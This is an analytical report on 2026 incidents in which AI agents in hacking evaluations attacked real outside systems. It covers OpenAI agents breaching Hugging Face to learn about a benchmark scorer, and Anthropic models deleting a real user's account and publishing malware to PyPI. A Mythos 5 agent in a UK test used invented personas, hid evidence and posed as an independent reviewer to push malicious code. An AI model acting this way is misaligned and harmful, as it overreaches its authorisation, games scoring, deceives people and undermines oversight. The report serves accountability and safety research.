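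The research model did most of the damage, but GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. One Sol agent reproduced an attack that another agent had developed and ran code on a Hugging Face production worker, but the platform denied it access when it tried to go further. Other Sol agents read ten protected rows of one dataset and copied a few private rows into a public dataset. Sol was a model that customers could use, and it entered a real company's systems after OpenAI switched off its classifiers and reduced its other safeguards. Because the research model's agents helped, it is hard to say how far Sol would have got alone.

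### How the two companies found out

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first, when its AI-assisted monitoring connected several suspicious signals. On 16 July, its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) made the attack public. By then the company had closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected servers and reported the case to law enforcement. It knew that an autonomous system had attacked it but not which model was involved. The attack had run over a weekend, and the improvements the company announced included paging a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the first serious alert had taken longer to reach someone.

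The responders had tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked their requests because the logs contained real attack commands. They switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model they ran on their own computers. Safeguards later blocked Wijk and colleagues' work inside OpenAI too, so the company gave them a version of Sol without cyber classifiers.

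On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but as a worried customer. It wanted to know whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data.

OpenAI discovered what its agents were doing through an alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July. The alert was about agents attacking OpenAI's own research infrastructure, not about Hugging Face. Some of these agents ran on a different internal model and regained administrator access using material that agents had left behind in earlier runs. That day, agents took control of a research cluster and read the 956 secrets, which included credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. At 17:34, an agent solved one of the ExploitGym tasks in the intended way. Staff began to stop the ExploitGym runs three minutes later, about five and a half hours after the alert.

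On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials in files from the agents' storage account and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face answered that it had already replaced two of them while responding to its own incident, and that OpenAI's package service and the same storage account had appeared in its investigation. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this exchange as the moment when OpenAI realised that the two incidents were one. OpenAI announced this the next day.

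The announcement of 21 July says that OpenAI's security team discovered the anomalous activity internally. That is true of the activity on OpenAI's network, but the statement could be misread as covering the attack on Hugging Face. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) lists among the later report's main findings that OpenAI did not know about that attack. OpenAI would probably have found the connection even if Hugging Face had said nothing, because it had the stolen credentials. But it would have done so no earlier than 20 July, a week after Hugging Face had ended the attack.

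Schneier, a security expert, asks why nobody is prosecuting OpenAI under the American computer-crime law. He compares the incident with the Morris worm, a program that spread across the early internet in 1988, and describes both as experiments that escaped from a lab. He adds that the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have caused an international crisis.

### The review by METR and Redwood Research

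OpenAI published its full technical report on 26 August, the same day METR and Redwood released their review. The three investigators had spent six days at OpenAI, spoken with nine of its researchers and received about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' reasoning. They also had the contents of the main message board, more than 70,000 messages and files. They accepted no payment, although OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000, for the analysis.

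The review was independent within limits that OpenAI set. The company chose the period, 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the material dates from 7 July or later. It agreed on seven questions with the investigators and could remove non-public information from their report. Wijk and colleagues state that, apart from omissions they mark, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. But they were not asked to judge the safeguards, the extent of the break-in or OpenAI's response. The public depends mostly on the two companies' accounts for those matters.

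About 1,200 agents communicated on the board, which is at most about 6% of the agents in the test if "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000. About 700 of the 1,200 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% took part. The research model accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack and Sol for about 5%.

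The agents on the board divided up the work. During its active periods, one agent sent about a tenth of all assignments. Others recruited agents with little of their token budget left and pressed them to try experiments that would probably ruin the recruits' own scores but could produce information for the rest. The investigators believe the group achieved things that a single agent of similar ability could not have, however long it ran. A test that scores each agent alone would miss this.

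These counts are more reliable than the investigators' account of why the agents acted. The transcripts were too long to read in full, so Wijk and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol analyse most of them and checked samples by hand. They caught Sol making mistakes and adopting the viewpoint of the agents it was studying. Because Sol had taken part in the attack, they could not rule out that it sometimes misled them. Agents had also falsified entries in at least 96 of the transcripts, although every case the investigators noticed was a small test. After tracing 100 random messages back to the agents that sent them, the investigators estimate that their data included slightly over 90% of the relevant activity.

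### Answers or information about the scorer?

OpenAI and the investigators disagree about the purpose of the attack. The evidence for a motive is mainly the text an agent produces while working through a problem, before it acts. OpenAI first described the models as "hyperfocused on finding a solution for ExploitGym", and still said in its August report that they went online to find the answers. Wijk and colleagues conclude that most of the agents were instead looking for information about the program that would score their work.

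Within four hours, the agents had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags and could produce a correct one without attacking the target, according to a summary by Greenblatt (2026). But agents had read the ExploitGym paper and inferred that the scorer would also examine how they had obtained the flag. So they looked for a way to make a stolen flag appear legitimate. Hugging Face seemed promising because it might hold records of earlier test runs, which could reveal how the scorer worked.

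This inference was wrong. The agents attacked Hugging Face to get around a check that OpenAI had not switched on. They could have received full marks by submitting the flags they had calculated.

The investigators had Sol classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour on 11 July. It classified 97 of them as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' runs. When it had to choose one main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or runs for about 30%. Wijk and colleagues had no time to check these classifications closely, and they warn that the two motives are often hard to separate. An agent that downloads a record of an earlier run might be looking for the answer, clues about scoring, or both.

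OpenAI's version fits what the agents took, since someone looking for solutions would look in benchmark datasets. But the same datasets could also contain clues about the scorer, so the theft is consistent with both accounts. The investigators' version better explains why agents that had judged their tasks impossible kept going, because for them there was no solution to steal. More direct evidence also supports it, despite doubts about how well Sol read the transcripts. The accounts differ less than the headlines suggest, because OpenAI's report also describes attempts to deceive the automated grader. In both accounts, the agents were trying to score points without doing the task as the testers intended.

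The difference matters for judging which outsiders are at risk. An agent looking for anything about how its work will be scored has many more possible targets than one looking for an answer, which only a few places might store. Some of the agents only vaguely expected Hugging Face to be useful. The first agent to run commands there wrote that the logs might help others even if the search for its own task failed.

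The agents' reasoning also shows that they could recognise the limits of their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another identified the uploads to Hugging Face as malicious and stayed out of the attack. A third avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's servers but kept using the stolen credentials. In another case, ethical objections stopped a plan to email the owner of a private dataset for access. Such objections rarely changed what the agents did. The investigators found no case in which an agent concluded that hacking Hugging Face was an intended part of its task, so a simple misunderstanding of scope does not explain the attack.

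The two reports also describe its outcome differently. OpenAI writes that the group of agents "successfully completed its objectives". Wijk and colleagues found that, by 13 July, the agents had not discovered a general way to fool the scorer, and that activity against Hugging Face dropped partly because it had produced nothing useful for that purpose. The agents did get into the company's systems and take benchmark data. It is unclear whether any of this raised a score, since the investigators did not examine the agents' final submissions.

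## What happened in tests connected to the internet by mistake?

In tests built by the contractor Irregular, models were able to attack real organisations because their machines had internet access by mistake. Unlike the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, they did not have to break out of a closed network first. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google have all confirmed such cases. The earliest known one dates from January 2026, but the companies did not discover the problem until late July.

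Anthropic's cases are the best documented. All happened in capture-the-flag tasks, and the model was told in each prompt that it was in a simulation without internet access. This was false because a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the tests connected to the internet. Each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, and neither company was monitoring closely enough to notice.

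On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face, Anthropic began searching the records of 141,006 test runs in which its models could have reached the internet. It stopped all its cyber tests that day and had identified three incidents by 24 July. They involved six runs, or about one in 23,500, four of which hit the same company.

Anthropic told Irregular and the three affected organisations on 27 July. The two organisations it could reach at first had not detected the intrusions, whereas Hugging Face had detected its own intruder. Anthropic discovered the attacks on the three organisations only because another developer's accident prompted it to review old records.

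Anthropic published its first account within a week of finding the incidents. Its much longer study, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), followed on 9 September and changed several of the conclusions. For this study, researchers restarted the models from chosen points in the recorded runs, sometimes after altering the evidence or adding a question. These replays help show how each model interpreted its situation, although they cannot fully reproduce the original tests.

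### Opus 4.7 and the company with the same name

Claude Opus 4.7 had to find the name of a particular user in a fictional company's chat application. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, the model attacked the intended target for about 1,800 actions without finding the name. It then searched for anything else belonging to the company and found the website of a real business with almost the same name.

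Four actions later, the model's reasoning described the site as real. It attacked the site anyway and downloaded the users' email addresses. It counted 433 users, called them real users of the app, and kept searching among them for the flag. About 50 actions after that, it deleted a user's account and read users' chat histories. It stopped only when the company's server no longer responded.

The other three runs went much the same way. Anthropic found that the model eventually recognised the company as real in all four runs, and that in two it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. The July account described this as the most serious of the three incidents because the model had extracted credentials and reached several hundred rows of production data. Only the September study reported the deletion.

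Opus 4.7 seems to have thought it had permission. When Anthropic interrupted replays with questions, the model said in 89% of its answers that the company was real, and in 75% that it was authorised to access the system. It usually guessed that the organisers had an arrangement with the company. When the researchers asked who had granted the permission and whether it covered a real company's production system, the model always conceded that the permission did not extend that far. Unprompted, it questioned ownership or authorisation in only 1.5% of replays.

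Changing the evidence had a similar effect. The model acted against the company's site in about 69% of unaltered replays. Adding a registration record that showed a business several years old made almost no difference (67%), which is what one would expect if the model already believed the company was real. A notice on the site that access was not permitted lowered the rate to 23%, and in nearly all of those cases the model only read from the site without changing anything. A direct note from the operator lowered the rate to zero.

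### Mythos 5 and the software package

Claude Mythos 5 reached the internet after about 30 actions. It soon decided to publish a harmful package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and wait for the fictional target company to install it.

At action 81, the model noted that the registry's defences against bots looked like those on the real internet. In its next reasoning step, it recognised that publishing the package on the real PyPI would be an attack on the outside world and "NOT okay". It then dismissed the concern because it did not recognise the authorities that had issued the security certificates for its connections, and it took the date, 2026, as proof that the environment was staged. The certificates were genuine and the date was correct.

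Mythos 5 took about 1,300 more actions before publishing the package, and it never seriously reconsidered. Most of those actions were attempts to open the accounts it needed, and it also looked for money to pay for a phone number. PyPI's security systems removed the package in less than an hour, but 15 real systems had already run it. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security firms that install new packages to check them for malware. One firm's scanner leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter the firm's live database. The model treated the scanners as scripted characters in the exercise and was preparing another package when its session ended.

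Anthropic tried to find out what the model knew by asking replayed copies whether their actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the decision to publish, up to 88% of answers acknowledged that they might. The share had fallen to about 15% by action 250 and was close to zero when the model published the package, although the evidence had not become weaker. Separate copies of Mythos 5 that were shown each result from the run in isolation judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. In the original run, the model had clearly described new evidence as real after only 1% of its actions.

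In other replays, the researchers strengthened the signs that the target was real just before the model committed to its plan. The share of replays in which the model said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still took the next step towards the attack in roughly 45%, about as often as before. Only an explicit statement that the system was live on the public internet reliably kept the model from publishing by that route. Even then, in 22% of replays, it looked for a simulated registry to attack instead.

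These results make it hard to accept that Mythos 5 simply made an honest mistake, but they don't show that it lied. Anthropic found no sign that the model was explicitly aware of reasoning dishonestly, and found only weak hints of unspoken doubt when it tried to read the model's internal state.

### The internal model that stopped

The third incident involved a research model that Anthropic used internally and considers roughly as capable as Mythos 5. The model worked on its assigned target machine until the test environment automatically shut that machine down after 24 hours. While looking for the missing machine, the model found the internet and spent about 50,000 tokens considering whether it was real. The model concluded that it was inside a sealed replica of the internet.

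The model then scanned about 9,000 targets. It assumed the machines near its old target belonged to other contestants, tried to enter several and got into one, where it downloaded files and installed a program to control the machine remotely. Later it recognised the name of a real company, declared it out of scope and stopped attacking it.

Anthropic most wanted to see this behaviour, but it rarely happened again. When the researchers replayed the run from the moment of recognition and let the model take up to ten more actions, it backed off in 5.5% of replays. If the model had the same independent chance of stopping in every further ten actions, it would have about a 43% chance of stopping within a hundred actions. But Anthropic doesn't know whether the chances are independent, because a model that has convinced itself once to continue might do so indefinitely.

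The model never backed off when the researchers replaced the company's name with an invented one, and it always backed off when they began its reasoning with a statement that the company was real. It was therefore unwilling to attack a company it had firmly identified as real, but it didn't reliably identify real companies as real.

### A fourth model that tried to give up

Anthropic's July search had missed some transcripts. In August, while collecting material for an outside review, the company found a fourth incident, from January, that involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. That brought the total to seven runs. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from tests and training unrelated to hacking, and had a model examine the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged. Anthropic found no other incident of similar or greater severity.

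The Opus 4.6 version accidentally made its target unreachable by giving it the same network address as another machine. It identified the task as now impossible and tried to abort it, but a fault in Anthropic's harness made the command fail. It tried to give up seven more times. Between attempts, it reached an outside organisation's machine, gained administrator access, changed settings and read one person's private information. The run ended when it used up its token budget.

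Unlike Mythos 5, this model never described its surroundings as a simulation. It treated the machines as part of the exercise and mentioned only briefly that they might belong to someone outside it. Anthropic considers this case less worrying than the other three, mainly because the model kept trying to quit. The failed command may have mattered a great deal. When researchers gave the internal research model a working way to end its task without penalty, it quit in every replay within four turns of discovering that its target was gone.

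### An operational failure or an alignment failure?

In July, Anthropic viewed this as closer to an operational failure because the models falsely believed that what they found was a simulation, and arguably had good reason to. Anthropic saw no model pursuing a goal of its own.

A false belief that it was in a simulation can't excuse what Opus 4.7 did, because the model knew it was attacking a real company. A weaker defence is that nobody had told it where to stop. None of the four prompts listed which systems were in scope, and the real company had nearly the same name as the target. The replays partly support this defence, because a clear prohibition from the operator stopped the attack completely.

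But the same replays show a fault in the model. When asked who had given it permission, Opus 4.7 could work out that nobody had, but it almost never raised the question itself, even while handling the personal data of people it had identified as real. A human penetration tester who found a stranger's customer database during a job would be expected to stop and call the client. The missing instruction explains how Opus 4.7 got into this position, but it does not make deleting a stranger's account acceptable.

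Anthropic has since moved towards this view. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, attributed the incidents to a failure of operational security and two alignment problems. The September study calls these problems biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness, a willingness to risk harm for the sake of a narrow task. Anthropic also admits that its July claims about what its models believed were too strong, given that they were based on what the models said they believed.

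A training choice by Anthropic may have contributed to the problem, in addition to the fault in a contractor's network settings. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of them with exercises that reward a model for respecting boundaries, such as accepting that a task is impossible. It released the version without these exercises because employees found it more usable and the company suspected that the exercises made the model lazy. Anthropic now says that removing them was a mistake and probably contributed to Mythos 5's behaviour.

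Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the machines had been isolated as intended. The failure to isolate them was an operational one that exposed outsiders to the models, and the models then behaved badly when they had the chance to do harm.

### Do newer models behave better?

The July account noted that the newest of its three models was the only one to stop, and called the pattern consistent with more advanced models responding more appropriately. It also warned that three isolated incidents were not a controlled comparison. Each model had a different task and saw different evidence. Opus 4.7 found a company with its target's name, which suggested a connection to the exercise, while the internal model found a company with no such connection. Swapping the tasks might have reversed the results. The 5.5% figure further weakens the evidence for the pattern, which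 rested on a single stop that the same model seldom repeated.

Anthropic built three kinds of simulated test to compare models more fairly by running them on the same scenarios. The first was a capture-the-flag task with no solution within its scope, and researchers counted the runs in which the model did something severely harmful, such as breaking into an outsider's system. The second gave the model ordinary software work that it could not complete without testing or crossing the limits of its sandbox. The third recreated a simplified version of the attack on Hugging Face. None of the eight production models carried out that attack, but a version of Opus 4.8 that researchers had deliberately trained to cheat on its tasks did so in 38% of runs. The table gives the rates of harmful actions and sandbox attempts, with models listed roughly from oldest to newest.

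| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action | Runs with an attempt to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Attempts to leave the sandbox decline with newer models, apart from a jump at Mythos 5, but harmful actions do not show the same decline. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did far better than Mythos 5 but slightly worse than Opus 4.7, the model that had attacked a company it knew to be real. Some of that slight difference could be chance, but the hacking test still does not show steady improvement from one generation to the next.

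In replays, the older Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 declined to proceed about 85% of the time at the point where the internal model began to approach its neighbours' machines. Mythos 5.1 declined about 75% of the time, and the new Opus 5 almost always went ahead.

Another flaw in the simulated tests is that Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. An automated tester was also trying to provoke bad behaviour, so the rates are probably higher than a fixed test would give. Anthropic is cautious about applying these rates to the real internet.

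### OpenAI, Meta and Google

Irregular notified OpenAI on 29 July of an incident in the same test environment, and OpenAI made it public on 4 August. OpenAI's model had also been looking for a fictional target whose name matched a real domain. It exploited a basic weakness in the real website, then found and used credentials to operate the site. Irregular had identified no impact beyond the site's data, but its audit was still under way.

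*Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reported that Meta confirmed a case in the same week. According to Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines*, Meta had learned of it from Irregular, was still investigating and promised a full report. Meta said that its model had neither escaped a secure environment nor carried out an advanced attack. This is only modestly reassuring, because none of the models in Irregular's tests needed to do either.

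Google said nothing publicly until 18 September, when it confirmed a *Wall Street Journal* report that Gemini had entered the systems of three companies during a test in May. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm, Google confirms* describes one case in which a real company shared the fictional target's name and the model guessed a password. In the other two, the model used credentials it had found in public repositories. Kerns (2026), in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, writes that the model reportedly retrieved no information from those systems.

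Google says that Gemini stopped in all three cases after identifying the companies as real. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports Google's explanation that it didn't announce the intrusions because its safety checks had worked as intended. This is only partly convincing. Stopping after a break-in is much better than what Opus 4.7 did, and three stops are better evidence than one. But Gemini had already used passwords to enter the companies' systems without permission, and the public has only Google's account of why it stopped. Anthropic also thought its internal model's stop was encouraging until it ran the replays.

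Irregular told all four developers in late July that they had the same problem. Constantin (2026) points out in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that the public learned of it in pieces over the next seven weeks.

### Irregular's account

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, published in August, focuses on the test with the shared name. In it, the model helped a malicious employee steal data from a medium-sized company. Irregular had checked that the fictional company's name was free but missed a little-known real domain. The prompt gave the target's internal addresses, and most runs stayed with them. In a handful, models from several developers targeted the real domain instead, so more than one developer's models seem to have attacked the same small company. Opus 4.7 found accounts there, with names like "ctf", that Anthropic suspects other AI agents had left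 behind.

Irregular argues that the disclosures all concern one underlying issue from a single test scenario and are "not materially separate incidents". Anthropic reports that each of its three incidents involved a different scenario. They also had different victims, and only one depended on a shared name. All three involved an open internet connection, but the computer scientist Alan Woodward objects in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* that a shared cause does not make them a single incident. He also complains that outsiders cannot check anything in Irregular's post. Irregular did not say how many incidents there were, only that they occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations.

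Irregular also argues that the incident with the shared name shows nothing notable about any particular model, because the real site was so poorly protected that most leading models could have broken into it. This is a fair point about hacking ability but is less persuasive about behaviour, since the models differed in what they did after they got in.

In November, Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, blamed human error and time pressure. He said in Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’* that the firm had not set up the isolation as intended and that it fixed the fault within a day. Irregular usually has 48 to 72 hours to complete a round of tests, which can include thousands of simulations. The deadline may explain a wrong setting, but the setting apparently went unnoticed for about six months.

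An independent account may still come from METR, one of the two organisations that reviewed OpenAI's incident. By 9 September, Anthropic had signed an agreement that gives METR wide access to transcripts and lets employees share confidential information with it. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks and can be extended, but METR does not appear to have published any findings from it yet. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), a separate METR review that came out on 20 October, is based only on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic had the right to veto its publication. For now, outsiders can check the Mythos 5 case against the transcript that Anthropic has released, but they have to rely on the companies' descriptions of the other cases.

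## What happened when the UK AI Security Institute allowed internet access on purpose?

In July 2026, agents in a test at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tried to attack real people over the internet. AISI had given them access deliberately, whereas OpenAI's agents had broken out of a closed network and someone had left the connection open by mistake in Irregular's tests. In the worst case, an agent invented people to persuade a real software developer to accept malicious code.

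### The design of the test

From 25 to 28 July, AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times on two cyber ranges, partly to compare a new range with an existing one. Each agent worked in a virtual machine that separated it from AISI's other computers but not from the internet. Its task was to break into three connected simulated environments and retrieve a flag.

AISI switched off the developers' cyber classifiers and gave the agents internet access so they could look things up and download tools, as a capable human attacker would.

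The prompt listed which systems were in and out of scope, but it did not set rules for using the internet or forbid social engineering (deceiving people to gain access). AISI explains that it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed such instructions.

In some runs, the prompt also mistakenly put a network off limits that the agent needed for the intended solution, so an agent that obeyed could not finish. Mythos 5 received this faulty prompt in 10 runs and tried to attack the forbidden network in 7 of them, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). AISI counts these attempts separately from what its agents did on the real internet.

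### Nineteen actions in ten runs

AISI found 19 actions on the live internet that went beyond the scope of the test. Two models were responsible for all of them.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 122 | 10 | 19 |

Most of the 19 actions came from one agent pursuing one plan, so the actions were not independent. Once that agent had decided to get its code into somebody's project, it needed accounts and had to message the developers and answer critics. One bad decision could therefore add several actions to the total.

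The runs were not fully independent. In one run, a Mythos 5 agent left a GitHub access token where anyone could find it. Agents in three other runs, including the Sol agent, found and used the token, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026), which draws on AISI's technical report, INC-2026-07-28-01. The first agent responded by leaving instructions for sharing the account, which GitHub later suspended. If all four runs are among AISI's ten, at most seven of the ten went wrong independently. AISI's agents found each other over the open internet, as OpenAI's agents had through a shared package service.

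The Hacker News warns that the totals of 17 actions for Mythos 5 and 2 for Sol are counts rather than rates, since AISI hasn't established that it tested the two models under matching conditions. It is fairer to compare the share of runs in which each model overstepped, which was 21% for Mythos 5 and 3% for Sol. If the two models had the same tendency and the runs were comparable and independent, chance would produce a gap this large only about 2% of the time. But the runs weren't all independent, because the Sol agent used a token that a Mythos 5 agent had left behind.

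The other five models took no unsanctioned actions, but this is limited evidence that any one of them is less likely to take them than Mythos 5. They averaged about nine runs each, and a model with Mythos 5's rate of unsanctioned actions would take none in nine runs about 12% of the time.

Sol's two actions had little effect. The agent first used the token to look for a connection between GitHub and the range, and registered accounts with outside internet services. It then exposed a server containing attack code to the public internet. OpenAI reports that the setup did not work and that there is no evidence that any outside system contacted the server.

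### The attempt on an open-source project

The most serious run lasted about 34 hours. The Mythos 5 agent first tried permitted methods and failed. It then concluded that a machine in the range took its software from GitHub, and looked there for a project it could tamper with. It chose one developer's project because a word in its name matched the theme of the range. That led it to a second developer, whose email domain matched an entry in the agent's own network records. Neither developer had any connection to AISI.

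The agent planned to add malicious code to the project and wait for an automatic update to carry it into the range. This is a supply-chain attack, in which the attacker reaches a target through software that the target trusts. The plan could not have worked, because the range did not use this project. But if the maintainer had accepted the code, it would have infected anyone who worked on the project and anyone who later downloaded the finished program.

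The agent submitted the code together with a genuine bug fix. It wrote to both developers under invented names and sent them files, some containing malicious code. It also left hidden instructions for any AI coding assistant that might read the project's pages.

The outsider who noticed was Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old student at the University of Texas at Dallas, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*. The agent's script looked suspicious, so he ran it in an isolated environment, which the agent then briefly controlled. The agent looked for credentials there but retrieved nothing. Demir then warned publicly that the submission contained malware.

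The agent denied it and rewrote the record of its changes to hide the evidence. It then used a second account to pose as a user of the software who had read the code and found nothing wrong. According to a passage of the technical report that Willison (2026) reproduces, the agent planned in its reasoning to delay this comment by a few minutes to make it look independent. The first account thanked the second for verifying the code. In all, the agent tried three versions of the malicious code, replacing each after somebody objected.

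The maintainer rejected and closed the submission. GitHub's rules also helped, because a project's automatic checks don't run on a newcomer's code until someone approves it. AISI admits that several attempts nearly succeeded, and that their failure depended on human vigilance rather than a reliable technical barrier. Maintainers of small projects may have little time to review code, and this one had a stranger's warning to help with the decision.

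The other runs were less focused. One agent placed malicious code in 145 GitHub repositories, and the code ran in at least 53 of the isolated containers that GitHub uses to update software automatically. AISI found no sign that the code escaped the containers, and GitHub regards code running in them as normal. According to XenoSpectrum's summary, Anthropic reviewed the eight other Mythos 5 runs and found a fake payment page for spreading malware and an attempt to log in to a real developer's account. In six of the eight, the model repeatedly tried to guess the evaluation computer's password. This seems to conflict with AISI's statement in August that no agent attacked its systems, unless AISI did not count the agent's own virtual machine as one of them.

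### Detection, containment and harm

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff began to review the agent's activity within minutes and soon found the malicious submission. Within about an hour of the alert, they had stopped the related tests, isolated the machines and blocked internal access to the most capable models.

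AISI responded quickly to the alert, but the unsanctioned actions had begun on 25 July. XenoSpectrum reports that the agent in the worst run continued until it reached its token limit. If so, AISI's intervention did not cut that attack short.

AISI told OpenAI about Sol's part on 3 August, six days after the alert and one day before it published its report. It spent some of those six days checking all 122 runs. It also notified GitHub before publication, worked with the company to remove what the agents had left behind, and contacted the people the agents had approached.

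AISI investigated and found no resulting real-world harm. That seems fair if harm means a compromised company or stolen data, but it leaves out some smaller problems. An agent briefly controlled a stranger's test environment, two developers received deceptive messages, and GitHub had to help clean up. AISI acknowledges that some actions had a limited effect in contained circumstances.

### AISI's diagnosis

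AISI's basic explanation is that the agent was trying to complete its task. Nobody told it to deceive anyone, but it kept looking for ways to solve the range, and some that it found involved deceiving people.

AISI thinks nearly impossible tasks push models towards more transgressive solutions, so the faulty prompts probably contributed. The prompts cannot fully explain the behaviour, because agents also overstepped in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended.

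The missing instructions about the internet may also have contributed, but the evidence on how much a better prompt would have helped is mixed. In Anthropic's replays of an earlier incident, a direct note from the operator stopped Opus 4.7 from attacking a real company. However, Mythos 5 ignored an explicit limit in 7 of the 10 runs with the faulty prompt. Those runs may be a poor guide because obeying the limit meant giving up, but they still suggest that AISI could not have relied on adding a sentence to the prompt.

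Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) also reports ambiguities in how each side expected the tests with internet access to run.

AISI admitted that it had judged the risk of open internet access to be acceptable for earlier generations of models, and that it did not revisit this judgement quickly enough as the models improved. An agent from 2024 could do little damage on the open internet. But by the summer of 2026 AISI had watched Mythos Preview take over a simulated company network, so its own test results showed that its containment was out of date.

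AISI also had a way to limit internet access, because it already used fine-grained network controls in all its evaluations except those in which it told agents to hack. According to The Hacker News, a plan to restrict the ranges to approved internet addresses had been on hold since April because AISI prioritized building harder ranges. Agents that only need to download tools do not need access to the whole internet. Anthropic notes that open internet access is no longer standard in AISI's cyber tests.

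### Was the outcome foreseeable?

Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, was surprised that AISI ran these agents without any network sandboxing. He found it "entirely unsurprising" that, without sandboxing and with the classifiers off, they attacked real targets. AISI says it had not anticipated the extent or severity of the behaviour. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that the institute called the Mythos 5 case its clearest example of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without being instructed to.

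The dates support Willison. OpenAI announced on 21 July that its agents had attacked Hugging Face during a hacking test, and AISI's evaluation started four days later with internet access. AISI therefore had recent public evidence that agents in such a test might attack outsiders, even with a barrier in place. It could not have known about Anthropic's incidents, which became public on 30 July.

The number of runs also made an attack on an outsider likely, even if one was unlikely in any single run. If each run had only a 2% chance of such an attack, the chance of at least one in 122 independent runs would be 91%.

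AISI has a better case about the deception. CyberScoop's *AISI, OpenAI report more ‘unsanctioned’ model hacks* emphasises, as AISI does, that this was not a sandbox escape. In the incidents known by 25 July, agents had attacked computers, whereas here an agent researched particular people, invented others and argued with a critic in public. AISI could reasonably have failed to predict that, but it didn't need to predict it to limit which addresses the agents could reach.

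Some commentators asked whether the incidents were a stunt to show off powerful models, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. That is implausible here, because an outsider witnessed the attack and AISI's report embarrassed the institute.

### What the agent believed

In August, AISI could not establish when the agent understood that it was acting on real people. The records contained mixed evidence. At one stage, the agent ruled out attacking the PyPI software registry because it did not want to cause real harm. Shortly before submitting its malicious code, it wrote that "it seems more likely that we're actually in 2026 and GitHub is genuinely real." iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* adds that the agent nevertheless seems to have decided that the developers were part of the exercise. AISI had only summaries of the model's reasoning at that point,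 and these may not be accurate.

AISI and Anthropic published separate follow-up studies on 23 October. In AISI's study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in a simulation so that the model could act without reaching anyone. They gave it a summary of its progress so far, then either let it continue or asked whether an attack would be harmful. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people.

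The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that changing the summary to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test did not lower the attack rate. In Anthropic's earlier replays of the PyPI case, however, explicitly telling Mythos 5 that the system was live kept it from publishing its package on PyPI. The two studies used different tasks and presented the information differently, so it is unclear which result is more typical.

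AISI calls this motivated reasoning, which is close to the biased reasoning that Anthropic had described in September. One sign was that when the model reasoned invalidly, it always concluded that the targets were simulated, never that they were real. Habit might also explain this pattern, since a model that has seen mostly artificial environments could lean towards "simulated" without being biased towards finishing its task. But habit does not explain why the model attacked after agreeing that real people would suffer.

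The replays also give a better comparison between models than the original counts. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Anthropic restarted the worst run from one point in the record, and Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. Järviniemi and colleagues also found similar but less prominent problems in models from several developers.

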